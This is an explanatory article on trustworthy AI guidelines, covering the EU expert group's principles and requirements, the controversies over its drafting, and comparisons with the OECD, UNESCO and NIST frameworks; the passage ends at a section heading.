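# Trustworthy AI guidelines: what they require of AI systems and what they leave out about users' situations

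## What does "trustworthy AI" mean, and where did the guidelines come from?

Trustworthy AI guidelines are lists of ethical principles and requirements for artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Expert groups, governments and standards bodies write the lists, and developers, companies or outside reviewers then check particular systems against them. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an independent expert group, define a trustworthy system as lawful, ethical and robust.

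Elsewhere the phrase has no settled meaning. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), a paper that grew out of discussions among institute leaders at George Washington University, traces the disagreement to four worldviews. Some of the confusion also comes from writers using "trust" and "trustworthiness" interchangeably, which Duenser and Douglas (2023) found happened often in the 172 papers on AI and trust they reviewed for *Who to Trust, How and Why*.

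### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude. When we trust someone, we accept being vulnerable to what they do because we expect them to behave as they should. Trustworthiness consists of the qualities that make a person or thing deserve trust.

Trust and trustworthiness can each occur without the other. An investor might trust their savings to a charming adviser who is running a fraud, while a patient might distrust a careful, competent doctor because an earlier doctor got a diagnosis wrong.

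Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, list influences on trust in AI that have little to do with how good a system is, including the user's expertise, personality and culture, and the risk they see in the task. Some people won't trust even the best model, and people often trust bad ones. Peters and Visser also distinguish trust from reliance, which is the act of taking a system's output into account when deciding or acting. An employee may rely every day on a tool from a company they distrust because the job requires it, so heavy use of a system is poor evidence that its users trust it.

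There is one more ambiguity. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and point out that researchers use "trustworthiness" both for a real attribute of a system and for what an observer believes about it. The second is better called perceived trustworthiness, since the observer can be wrong. (Trust that matches what the system deserves goes by the name of calibrated trust.)

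### From a principle to a question

When a bank uses software to score loan applications, the firm that built the software is the developer, the bank is the deployer, and the loan officer who works with the scores is the end-user. The applicant is an affected person because the score helps decide whether they get the loan, although they may never see it. One organisation can hold two of these roles, as when a bank builds its own software.

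The European guidelines are written mainly for the first two, whom they call "AI practitioners". *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) quotes the definition, which covers everyone who develops, deploys or uses AI systems, except those who use them as end-users or consumers. Practitioners should inform and protect end-users and consumers, and involve them as stakeholders.

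Smuha coordinated the expert group, and describes its main task as getting from principles to practice. Many ethical principles for AI already existed by 2018, but developers lacked practical guidance on how to apply them. The experts worked from the general to the specific in three steps, each with its own chapter in the guidelines. They began with four principles drawn from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and human rights law: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability (roughly, that people can get an explanation of what a system does and why). From these they derived seven requirements, including human oversight and accountability. Then they turned each requirement into questions for an assessment list.

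Explicability shows how the steps connect. The principle is hard to disagree with, but it is also hard to check. At the next level it becomes the requirement of transparency, which the experts divided into traceability, explainability and communication. Communication includes making people aware that they are dealing with an AI system, and an assessor can answer yes or no to whether the system tells them. Each step makes the text easier to apply, but it also means more is decided before anyone has looked at a particular system and the people who work with it.

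### The European expert group

The European Commission announced an AI strategy in April 2018 and set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) in June. Its 52 members came from 28 countries and included academics and representatives of companies, consumer organisations, other civil society groups and trade unions. The Commission asked the group to write ethics guidelines for practitioners and policy recommendations for European institutions and governments, and gave it about nine months for the guidelines. Smuha reports heavy criticism of that timetable, including from some members.

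The European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* came out on 18 December 2018, and the public consultation drew more than 500 comments before it closed on 1 February 2019. *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework*, written by the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch with members of a Swiss research task force, objected to the label itself. Other commenters wanted more attention to how ethical problems differ between contexts, and advice for cases where two requirements conflict. The experts tried to address both. They added a passage on trade-offs, which states that if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, nobody should develop or use the system in that form. They also widened the scope from AI "made in Europe" to all AI used there.

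The group never settled whether to treat future human-level AI as an ethical risk, and members were still arguing about it in the last hour of their last meeting. They nevertheless adopted the guidelines by consensus, and no one used the option to write a dissenting opinion. The consensus was weaker than it sounds, because the first page warns that members do not necessarily agree with every statement in the document.

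The final guidelines appeared on 8 April 2019 with an untested assessment list. The experts had meant to try the list on a few real cases before publishing it, but ran out of time. A pilot followed from 26 June to 1 December 2019. According to the European Commission, feedback on the list came through a survey of those who had registered, in-depth interviews with representative organisations, and comments that anyone could upload to an online forum. In July 2020 the group presented the revised version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a checklist that developers and deployers use to assess their own systems.

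The guidelines were meant both to protect people and to encourage the adoption of AI. In the draft that the European Commission circulated in 2018, the experts expected their approach to generate user trust and so help AI to spread, and they hoped for a "unique brand of AI" that would give Europe a lead. The link between ethics and user trust is less certain than they suggested. Of the 172 papers that Duenser and Douglas reviewed, 108 discussed trust in connection with transparency and explainability, and many assumed that explanations build trust. Tests of this assumption had unclear results, and transparency sometimes reduced trust. A likely reason, which Peters and Visser mention, is that an explanation can expose a fault the user would otherwise have missed. Users should then trust the system less, although that does not encourage adoption.

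### Lawful, ethical and robust

The draft had two components. One combined fundamental rights, regulation and ethical principles, and the other was technical robustness. Many commenters complained that this conflated law and ethics. At worst, they thought, it invited "ethics-washing", in which companies or governments offer ethical commitments in place of binding rules. The group asked a small legal task force to remove that risk, and the final text has three components.

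Under the guidelines, trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust. Lawful means that the system, and the people and organisations behind it, comply with all applicable laws. Being ethical requires more than legal compliance, because laws can lag behind the technology or differ from ethical norms. Robust means that the system is technically reliable and suited to its social surroundings, which is required because well-meant systems can still do harm by accident.

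The guidelines cover only the second and third. Legal duties already bind developers and deployers regardless of any voluntary document, and an expert group cannot create new ones. A company could therefore work through every item in the guidelines and still not know whether its system is legal. The group put its advice on new laws in its second document, the policy recommendations of June 2019, where it asked the EU to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for systems that could significantly affect people's lives.

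Some critics faulted the group because the guidelines were voluntary. Smuha, who helped organise the work and is defending it, replies that this complaint is at best aimed at the wrong body, since the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines. That seems right about the group, but it leaves open whether the Commission should have started with non-binding guidelines.

### Can anyone trust a machine?

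Another criticism is that the phrase "trustworthy AI" is a mistake, because machines are the wrong kind of thing to trust. Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, argues that trust is a relationship between peers, in which one party believes the other's promises without knowing for certain what the other will do, and that an AI system is not anyone's peer. Bryson also argues that people shouldn't need to trust AI, because engineers can build and document a system so that others can find out how likely it is to do its assigned task, and can hold a human being to account when it causes damage. Societies already do this with banks and governments, even though the brains of their staff are far harder to inspect than any software.

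Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, breaks trust into several parts. If A trusts B to do something, A is confident that B will do it, believes that B is competent to do it, and is vulnerable if B does not. A machine can meet all these conditions, as a self-driving car can for its passenger. But A may also feel betrayed if B fails, and Ryan thinks this part of trust doesn't apply to machines. Someone may be disappointed when a lift breaks down, but it hasn't betrayed them as a friend would by passing on a secret.

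The difference lies in motive, and philosophers disagree about which motive trust requires. On the affective account, the trusted party must act out of goodwill towards the person relying on it, and no current system cares that someone is counting on it. On the normative account, the trusted party must act from a commitment to that person and be a fit target for blame if it fails, which a program cannot be. The rational account treats trust as a prediction from past behaviour, regardless of motive. AI meets this standard, but Ryan denies that meeting it is enough for trust. Women whose sexist employer treats them well only for fear of legal sanctions can predict decent treatment and rely on it, yet it would be odd to say that they trust the employer. Ryan's conclusion depends on this example succeeding, because the rational account is the only one of the three on which a machine qualifies.

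In a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Jonathan Tallant of the University of Nottingham and a co-author use "trustability" to refer to whether something is a genuine candidate for trust. That has to be clear before anyone asks whether it is trustworthy. A hammer, for example, can be a good hammer without being trustable or trustworthy.

The expert group heard this objection during the consultation and added a paragraph in reply. The experts wrote that trustworthy AI concerns the system "in its overall context", including everyone who develops, deploys and uses it and the processes they follow. On this view, a person who trusts a diagnostic tool also trusts the company that tested it and the hospital that supervises it, both of which can have commitments and can let people down. Duenser and Douglas similarly describe a "duality of trust", with reliance on the technology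 and trust in its supplier.

Ryan partly agrees, since people who buy on eBay rely on the website and may properly trust the firm. But Ryan objects that the guidelines still count the technology itself as something that can be trustworthy, alongside the people and the processes. Ryan fears that this lets developers shift responsibility onto their product. Bryson has the same fear about treating AI systems as legal persons, and calls such a person "the ultimate shell company".

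Others defend the phrase by distinguishing trust in AI from trust between people. *Keep Trusting* argues for treating the two as separate notions with a common core, so that a machine need not have goodwill to be trustworthy in its own sense. *Beyond the algorithm* summarises the account of the philosophers Simion and Kelp, who define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations and hold that an AI system has obligations that come from its function. Al, in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, opposes applying trust to AI but concedes that the usual objections have gaps, since some people do experience trust in AI systems, and people also trust animals and institutions.

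This dispute matters less for assessment than its tone suggests. Bryson wants logs, documented testing and someone to hold liable, which is close to the guidelines' list of traceability, auditability and redress. Under either view, an assessor would examine the organisation as well as the model.

The guidelines leave open where an assessor should begin. One way is to check the system against a predefined set of principles, requirements or questions. *Between map and maze*, a review of research on healthcare AI, places 30 of 82 publications in a cluster that treats trust this way, as adherence to set qualities. A user-perspective assessment starts from what users say about a system in a real situation of use, and uses that to identify improvements. The two approaches can produce different findings because trust in AI varies with the system, the individual and the context, as *Principles for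 understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) concludes. At a bank that uses AI credit scoring, for example, an assessor with a checklist would ask whether each score comes with an explanation. An interviewer might ask a loan officer about the last time they overrode a score, and learn that nobody has time to read the explanations.

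## What do the European guidelines require of an AI system?

The four principles and seven requirements in the European guidelines are based on five families of fundamental rights that people in the EU already have. Neither the principles nor the requirements are listed in order of importance.

### From rights to principles

The first family of rights, respect for human dignity, means that every person has a worth nobody may diminish, so developers and deployers should treat people as individuals and not merely as data. Freedom of the individual includes protection from coercion, surveillance, deception and manipulation. Respect for democracy, justice and the rule of law means that AI systems must not undermine elections or deny people due process. The family on equality, non-discrimination and solidarity covers groups at risk of exclusion. Citizens' rights concern dealings with public authorities,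 such as voting, petitioning an administration or seeing its documents.

The European Commission's draft of December 2018 gives an example of how a principle follows from a right. If every person has inherent worth, people should be free to make choices about their own lives, which is the principle of autonomy. To choose freely, people must know what the choice involves, so they need enough information to give or refuse informed consent. The experts conceded that in practice, values often come before the rights and principles that are supposed to support them.

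The principles also have a second origin, in medical ethics. The AI4People project had compared nine principles from an EU ethics advisory group with 36 others and sorted them under four headings that Beauchamp and Childress had proposed for medicine: do good, do no harm, respect autonomy and be just. It added explicability as a fifth, and the draft adopted all five. Much the same list could therefore have been drawn up without the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The link to rights is still useful, because an assessor who is unsure what "fairness" means can consult decades of law on equality. Access Now's *Algorithmic accountability* also treats the grounding in human rights as a source of the principles' force.

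The final text has four principles. Respect for human autonomy requires that people who interact with an AI system keep control over their own lives, and that the system doesn't deceive or manipulate them. At work, the system should support people and leave them real choices. Prevention of harm covers mental and physical harm to people, as well as harm to the natural environment and other living beings. It requires particular care where one side has more power or information than the other, as an employer does with its employees.

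Fairness has a substantive and a procedural side. Substantive fairness means distributing benefits and costs justly, without unfair bias. Procedural fairness means that people can contest a decision and obtain redress, for which they need to know who is answerable for the decision and how it was made. Explicability addresses the second need, and how much explanation people are owed depends on the stakes. The experts contrast a poor shopping recommendation, which raises little ethical concern, with a system that helps decide whether a prisoner gets parole.

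Under the guidelines, developers should build the requirements into a system's design, and deployers should make sure that the systems they use and the products they sell meet them. End-users and the wider public should know about the requirements and be able to ask others to uphold them.

### Human agency and oversight

The requirement for human agency and oversight follows from respect for autonomy. If a system could interfere with fundamental rights, someone should assess that risk before development starts. Users should have the knowledge and tools to make informed decisions about the system and, where possible, to challenge it. People should also be able to oversee it. The European Commission lists three approaches to oversight: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command.

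A bank could apply any of the three forms of human oversight to its credit scoring. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision, so a loan officer would confirm or reject each score before the applicant heard the result. With a human on the loop, people intervene during design and then monitor the system in operation. Staff wouldn't look at each score, but they would notice if refusals doubled in a week and could investigate. With a human in command, a person oversees the system's overall activity, including its social and economic effects, and decides when and how to use it. The bank's managers might restrict scoring to small loans, let officers override it, or stop using it.

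The experts considered it impossible or undesirable in many cases to put a human in the loop. A filter for card fraud, for instance, has to act before anyone could read the details of the payment. Their general rule is that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

In the draft, the experts also wanted employees to be free to decide against a system's recommendation. A credit-scoring system fails this requirement if the officer has to confirm every score and cannot enter a different decision.

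### Technical robustness and safety

A system should reliably do what its developers intended and do as little damage as possible when something goes wrong. Developers are responsible for most of this work. They should protect the data, the model and the underlying hardware and software against attack, and plan for failure. The European Commission's draft gives two examples of a fallback plan: the system switches from a statistical method to fixed rules, or it asks a human operator before continuing.

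The remaining parts are accuracy, reliability and reproducibility. An accurate system makes correct predictions or classifications, and where some errors are unavoidable, it should indicate how likely they are. A reliable system works properly across a range of inputs and situations. A reproducible system behaves the same way when someone repeats a test under the same conditions. It can still be unreliable, for example if it misreads photographs taken at night the same way every time.

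Small changes in the data can make an image-recognition system confuse a school bus with an ostrich, an example the experts used in the draft. A self-driving car that relied on such a system would fail the requirement even if the system's average score were excellent, because an attacker could cause the error on purpose.

### Privacy and data governance

The European guidelines require organisations that handle personal data to have rules about who may see it and in what circumstances. A well-being app that an employer offers its staff would fail this requirement if any manager could open the logs.

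In the European Commission's draft guidelines, privacy covers both the information users enter and whatever the system generates about them over time, such as a record of how they respond to recommendations. Records of behaviour can reveal a person's sexual orientation, religion or political views, and whoever holds the records can use this information to their own advantage.

The requirement also covers the quality and integrity of data, which matter even when nobody's privacy is at risk. Developers normally train a system on one part of their data and test it on another. The draft warns against letting images of the same person end up in both parts. The system may then do well in the test because it was trained on images of that person, and the result is a poor guide to how it will perform on new people. Developers should test and document their data at each stage, and an organisation that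 buys a system should apply the same care to it.

### Transparency

Traceability, the first part of transparency, means documenting the data, labelling and algorithms that led to a decision. These records can show how a result came about, which helps people find a mistake and avoid repeating it. The experts acknowledged in the European Commission's draft that such records cannot always show why a system reached a result.

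Explainability is more demanding. When a system significantly affects people's lives, they should be able to demand a timely explanation suited to their level of knowledge, since a layperson needs a different explanation from a regulator. The organization deploying the system should also be able to explain how much the system influences its decisions and why it uses the system. A bank doesn't meet this requirement if it tells a rejected applicant only that "the system gave you 412 points".

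It is less clear how a bank with a complex model could comply. In *No red lines*, an article based on interviews with members of the expert group, Klöver and Fanta point out that designers can make algorithms easier to explain by giving up some accuracy, and that researchers had not yet found an acceptable solution. Sabine Köszegi, a professor of labour science in Vienna, told them that work on the guidelines had above all shown the need for more research on explainability.

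The guidelines also cover systems whose individual results nobody can explain. For these systems, developers and deployers may have to offer other measures, such as traceability, auditability and openness about what the system can and cannot do. This lets complex models meet the guidelines, but a rejected applicant still doesn't learn what to change before applying again.

### Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness

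A system can discriminate without anyone intending it, because machine learning picks up patterns in data, including patterns that result from past prejudice or from a sample that leaves some people out. Discrimination can also be deliberate, and the European Commission's draft mentions people who manipulate data to exclude a group. Developers should look for bias while collecting data, before the system learns from it.

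The requirement includes accessibility as well as avoiding unfair bias. People should be able to use a system regardless of age or disability. A railway station that replaces its ticket office with a voice-controlled machine fails this requirement if the machine cannot recognise the speech of a passenger with a speech impairment and there is no other way to buy a ticket.

The last part is stakeholder participation. The experts considered it advisable to consult the people a system may affect, and to keep collecting feedback after deployment. An employer that introduces AI, for example, should inform and consult its workers throughout. This requirement gives the people who work with a system the most direct say of all the requirements, but "advisable" is weaker than the language in most of the others. It is therefore hard to tell whether a developer that consults nobody has failed the requirement.

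### Societal and environmental well-being

A company might tune a companion chatbot to keep people talking for as long as possible. If lonely users then see less of their friends, the chatbot fails this requirement, even if they are all satisfied with it. The experts were concerned that constant contact with social AI systems could change people's relationships and harm their mental health. They also asked for care with systems that could affect democratic processes, especially elections.

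The environmental part covers the whole supply chain. Developers should examine how much energy and other resources they use, especially in training, and choose less harmful options. In a footnote to the European Commission's draft, the experts mention minerals for batteries, which often come from uncertified mines where people work in inhumane conditions.

Societal and environmental well-being is the hardest requirement to hold anyone responsible for. A developer can measure the electricity used to train a model, but the guidelines set no limit on it. Many systems together affect public debate, and no single developer or deployer controls their combined effect.

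### Accountability

Accountability supports the other six requirements, because it concerns who has to answer for a system and how others can check it. Auditability means that internal or external auditors can examine the algorithms, data and design. Companies needn't publish their trade secrets, but independent auditors should be able to examine systems that affect fundamental rights. Organisations should also identify and report harmful effects, and protect whistle-blowers, trade unions and others who raise concerns.

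People harmed by an AI system need redress, and the right kind depends on the harm. If a system misreads a claim for medicine and wrongly rejects it, money may be enough, according to the European Commission's draft. After discrimination, an explanation and an apology might matter at least as much as money.

Accountability includes redress and rules for handling trade-offs. Suppose a benefits office's software stops someone's payments by mistake. The office refers the person to the software company, which says it deals only with the office. The system fails on redress, even if it is usually accurate.

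### When requirements conflict

Meeting one requirement can make it harder to meet another. To find out whether a system discriminates against an ethnic group, a developer may need to know people's ethnicity, which there are good privacy reasons not to collect. Publishing how a fraud detector works would help customers understand it, but it would also help dishonest customers evade it.

The final guidelines use predictive policing as an example of how two principles can conflict. In predictive policing, police analyse data to estimate where crime is likely or who may commit it. Kent Police in the United Kingdom used one such system, PredPol. These systems may reduce crime, which serves the principle of prevention of harm, but they can also involve surveillance that restricts individual liberty, which conflicts with the principle of respect for autonomy.

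The guidelines describe how to reach a decision in such conflicts but contain no fixed solution. A police force would identify the interests and values at stake and evaluate the risk that each option poses to ethical principles and fundamental rights. The overall benefits should substantially exceed the foreseeable risks to individuals. Whoever makes the decision must be accountable for it. The force should rely on evidence and argument, document its reasons, and keep reviewing the decision.

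Some rights are exempt from this weighing. In a passage Smuha quotes, the experts describe certain fundamental rights as absolute and give human dignity as an example. If the system violated human dignity, the police force would have to change or abandon the system, however much it reduced burglary.

Suppose the force finds that the software reduces burglaries in one district by a fifth, while officers stop many more innocent residents there. The procedure doesn't set how many prevented burglaries would justify one needless stop, so two forces could follow it carefully and reach opposite decisions. The experts accepted this, writing that nobody could expect practitioners to find the right solution from the principles alone. They wanted society to settle such tensions through accountable deliberation.

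There is a good case for that, because how much surveillance a town should accept is a political question, and an expert group in Brussels has no mandate to answer it. But in practice, the organisation that wants to use the system does the weighing, and it has an interest in the result. Written reasons help outsiders challenge a decision only if outsiders can see those reasons. The same organisation also judges whether the exemption for dignity applies, and few police forces would conclude that their own software violates human dignity.

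### From the December draft to the final text

*EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a post on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, found that the final framework is more streamlined than the draft and covers existing law and conflicts between requirements more fully. The streamlining is clearest in the list of requirements, which went from ten to seven, mostly because some were merged.

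| Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|
| Governance of AI autonomy (human oversight); respect for human autonomy | Human agency and oversight |
| Robustness; safety | Technical robustness and safety |
| Respect for privacy; data governance | Privacy and data governance |
| Transparency | Transparency |
| Non-discrimination; design for all | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
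| No separate requirement | Societal and environmental well-being |
| Accountability | Accountability |

The group cut the principles from five to four by dropping beneficence, the principle that AI should do good. Smuha calls this one of the most controversial points in the discussions. Part of the idea remains in the well-being requirement that AI systems should benefit all human beings, including future generations.

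The draft gave little guidance on conflicts. The experts wrote that there was no set way to deal with trade-offs, suggested going back to the rights and principles, and advised organisations to involve an ethics expert. The duties to document a trade-off and to abandon a system if no trade-off is acceptable are much firmer.

Other passages became weaker in the final text. The European Commission's draft contains the sentence "Citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government." In the final text, the experts dropped this sentence and accepted scoring if it has a clear justification and is proportionate and fair. The draft itself was inconsistent. A few pages later, the experts described large-scale scoring of people's moral character by public authorities as a danger "especially" when it is disproportionate or breaches fundamental rights, which implies that some such scoring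 might be acceptable.

That later passage is in a section called "Critical concerns raised by AI", which also covers identifying people without their consent, AI systems that pass for human, and weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. The section ends with longer-term possibilities, such as conscious machines and AI that repeatedly improves itself. The experts noted above the section that they had not agreed on how serious these concerns were. In the final guidelines, the concerns appear in a closing section of examples, alongside the opportunities AI offers.

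### The missing red lines

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the expert group, gave Klöver and Fanta a less favorable account of how the text had changed. He said the group had initially asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", meaning things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. They held several workshops and drew up a list that included citizen scoring, automated identification of people by facial recognition, AI systems that operate in disguise, and research on autonomous weapons. Industry representatives then pressed the group to remove the term "red lines", and neither it nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final version.

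Klöver and Fanta counted 23 company representatives among the 52 experts, and 26 from industry once they included lobbying associations. The group had four experts in ethics and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights, but no academic expert on data protection. Ursula Pachl, a member from the European consumer organisation BEUC, called the group too industry-dominated. In her view, the software company SAP had three voices in it: its own AI expert, a lobbying association, and the group's chairman, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. Pachl named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobbying association Digitaleurope, as a driving force behind the removal of the red lines. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

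Metzinger called the final guidelines "ethics washing", a complaint some commenters had already made about the draft. In his view, companies join ethical debates to delay or prevent laws. Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019) reports his call for universities to take the debate away from industry. The mathematician Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shared Metzinger's criticism and disappointment. He had worked with Metzinger on passages that the final version omitted, so his agreement is not independent.

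In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the guidelines lukewarm and "deliberately vague", but also the best document in the world on the subject. Two years later he told Forschung & Lehre (2021), a German magazine, that the basic European idea was exactly right. He argued that Europe had already lost parts of the technology race to the United States and China, and that technology people could trust on ethical grounds might set it apart.

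Smuha first defends the group's composition, arguing that companies had to take part because they were the ones who would apply the guidelines voluntarily. Because the text needed consensus, no set of stakeholders could impose its views on the others. On the most controversial points, such as beneficence and human-level AI, the divisions often did not follow stakeholder lines. Smuha adds that nobody had declared a moratorium on new laws, and that the group, in its policy recommendations, called for the EU to explore binding rules on the "critical concerns".

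Klöver and Fanta's reporting supports Smuha's account of the dispute over human-level AI. They identify the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi as the members who threatened to withdraw if the long-term risks stayed in. The reporters say that only a footnote about those risks remained, stating that some members took them seriously and many others considered them unrealistic.

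The argument from consensus is weaker for the red lines. A consensus rule stops any group from forcing a sentence into the text, but it also lets a determined group keep one out. If consensus had failed, the rules provided for a vote, and 26 industry representatives voting together could not have been outvoted by the other 26 members. Industry therefore had the means to remove the red lines, and the missing sentence on government scoring fits Metzinger's description. This doesn't prove that industry removed them, since the account comes from members who lost the argument.

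The final text exempts human dignity from trade-offs, so Metzinger went too far when he also told Klöver and Fanta that the document no longer contained any non-negotiable ethical principles. But without a red line that bars governments in advance from building citizen scoring systems, someone has to argue, case by case, that a particular system violates the absolute right to dignity.

The phrase "ethics washing" can be misleading. *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics* (van Maanen, 2022) explains that some academics have concluded from it that other tools should replace ethics, while others warn against rejecting ethics because it is misused. Van Maanen sees part of the problem in conventional ethics, which focuses on principles, dilemmas and theory. Metzinger thought ethics alone could not supply the binding, enforceable and democratically legitimate rules he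 wanted, but he did not reject ethics either.

In his 2019 op-ed, Metzinger wrote that, realistically, only the next European Commission could draw convincing red lines. After that Commission published a White Paper on AI in February 2020, he and a fellow ethicist from the group complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background) that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. In 2021 the same Commission proposed the AI Act, which now prohibits certain practices, including some forms of social scoring.

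## How do the other main frameworks differ from the European one?

On 22 May 2019, six weeks after the European guidelines appeared, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its own in 2021. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC have published texts mainly for organisations.

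All of these texts are voluntary and share much of their vocabulary with the European guidelines. They differ from the guidelines mainly in whom they address and in how much they leave undecided until someone examines a particular system in use.

### The OECD principles

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles for trustworthy AI:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
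- human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, which cover fairness and privacy
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

It also has five recommendations for governments, such as investing in AI research and helping workers through changes in the labour market. More than 50 experts did the preparatory work in four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019, while the European group was still drafting its own text.

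An OECD recommendation has no legal force, but governments that adhere to it commit politically to doing their best to implement it. According to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, 47 jurisdictions had endorsed the principles by the 2024 update, including the European Union, which therefore supports both the OECD principles and its own guidelines.

The OECD has revised the text twice. In November 2023 it changed the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that the principles apply to systems that generate content. Under the broader revision of May 2024, developers and deployers should now address misuse and uses outside a system's intended purpose, and people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. That revision also added references to misinformation and environmental sustainability. The next report on how the principles are working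 is due by 2029.

The OECD uses the term "AI actors" for everyone with an active role in a system's life cycle, including individuals who operate AI. A loan officer who works with credit scores could therefore be an AI actor, whereas the European definition of "practitioners" excludes end-users. Being an AI actor mostly brings duties, since actors are accountable for a system's proper functioning according to their role. The OECD offers more to the people a system affects, who should receive information that lets them understand an output and challenge it if it harms them.

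Three of the five principles refer to context. AI actors should, for example, provide information that is "appropriate to the context". But the Recommendation has no procedure for determining what is appropriate in a given context, so a bank has to work out for itself what its loan officers need.

### UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) sets out four values and ten principles. The values are human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Most of the principles, such as privacy, human oversight and accountability, have a European counterpart. UNESCO adds public awareness and literacy, as well as proportionality, under which anyone who wants to use AI should justify using it at all. For example, an assessor could conclude that a benefits office has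 no good reason to automate a decision, and would then not need to examine the software.

UNESCO's text also sets firmer limits than the European guidelines. It rules out using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance and, as a rule, leaving life-and-death decisions to AI systems. The European experts had dropped a similar sentence about government scoring two years earlier. But UNESCO's limits are only recommendations, because member states apply the text voluntarily.

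The Recommendation first addresses those states, which both use AI and make laws about it. It also offers guidance to all "AI actors", a term that here explicitly includes end-users as well as programmers, companies and universities. Like the OECD, UNESCO therefore gives users some of the responsibility.

In one passage, UNESCO says that AI should improve people's quality of life. Unusually, it lets individuals and groups decide for themselves what "quality of life" means, provided their definition doesn't violate anyone's rights or dignity. UNESCO doesn't explain how a developer would find out what they want.

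Where principles conflict, UNESCO calls for a "contextual assessment" that involves the people concerned. It also requires any limit on human rights to have a lawful basis and be necessary and proportionate. UNESCO sets no separate test for trustworthiness, which it treats as the outcome of putting the principles into practice, with monitoring throughout a system's life.

UNESCO has not replaced the 2021 text. An entry in a policy database that the OECD updated in May 2026 still describes that version.

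### NIST's framework

NIST is a US government agency that works on measurement and technical standards. It released its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023, after Congress directed it to produce guidance for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. NIST starts from risk, whereas the European experts started from fundamental rights. Under the framework, an organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate, then looks for the risks of a particular system and deals with them.

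The chapter on trustworthiness, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists seven characteristics. A trustworthy system is:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure, and resilient to unexpected events
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- protective of privacy
- fair, with harmful bias managed

Validity and reliability are the base for the other characteristics. A system is valid if there is objective evidence that it meets the requirements for a specific use. A fraud detector that works well on card payments may therefore be invalid for insurance claims, even if it is secure. Accountability and transparency relate to all the other characteristics, much as accountability supports the other six requirements in the European guidelines.

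NIST separates three ideas that the European guidelines group under transparency. Transparency covers what happened in a system, explainability covers how the system reached a decision, and interpretability covers why it did so and what the result means for the user. A loan officer, for example, may need only interpretability.

Two European requirements, human oversight and environmental impact, are not among the framework's seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. They appear elsewhere in the framework, as things for an organisation to document and assess.

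NIST also expects the importance of each characteristic to vary with the situation, and all seven rarely apply in the same setting. People have to choose the measures and thresholds. An organisation can measure whether a more private system would be less accurate, but the measurement doesn't settle which of the two it should prefer.

#### Govern, map, measure and manage

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions. In govern, organisations set policies, assign responsibility and build habits of thinking about risk, and this work continues throughout. In map, they establish the context in which a system will operate. In measure, they test the system for the trustworthy characteristics and track the risks found in mapping. In manage, they decide which risks to treat first and what to do about them, which may include switching the system off. NIST expects most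 organisations to begin with map once they have some governance in place, but it doesn't intend the functions as a checklist or a fixed sequence.

Suppose a bank applied the functions to credit scoring. Under govern, it would name the people responsible for the system and decide how often to review it. Under map, it would work out which staff will use the scores, for which loans, and who could be harmed by a wrong score. Under measure, it would compare error rates between groups of applicants, in conditions close to those in its branches. Under manage, it might restrict the system to small loans and record the remaining risks.

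Map is the function that bears most directly on users. Its first item is for the organisation to understand and document the system's intended purposes, the laws and norms of the setting, the types of users "along with their expectations", and the likely effects on individuals and communities. The suggested actions in *Map*, part of NIST's online playbook, include examining social norms and the physical environment, deciding whether the system will support or replace human judgement, and asking whether a solution without AI would be more trustworthy. After mapping, organisations should know enough to decide whether to go ahead, and they may consider stopping if the risks prove too difficult to map.

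A bank that did this thoroughly could discover before launch that its loan officers have no time to read explanations. But it could also do this badly, because the framework leaves much to the organisation's discretion. Under the map function, an organisation's contact with end-users may vary with the risk, the makeup of its team and its policies. Under the measure function, it consults users and affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". A manager could guess what the officers expect, write it down without asking any of them, and consider the item complete.

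NIST also asks organisations to give end-users a way to report problems and appeal results, to consult them on how to measure risk, and to keep collecting their input after deployment. This is more specific than the European advice to consult people whom a system may affect, but the organisation still decides what to do with what users tell it.

#### The pending revision

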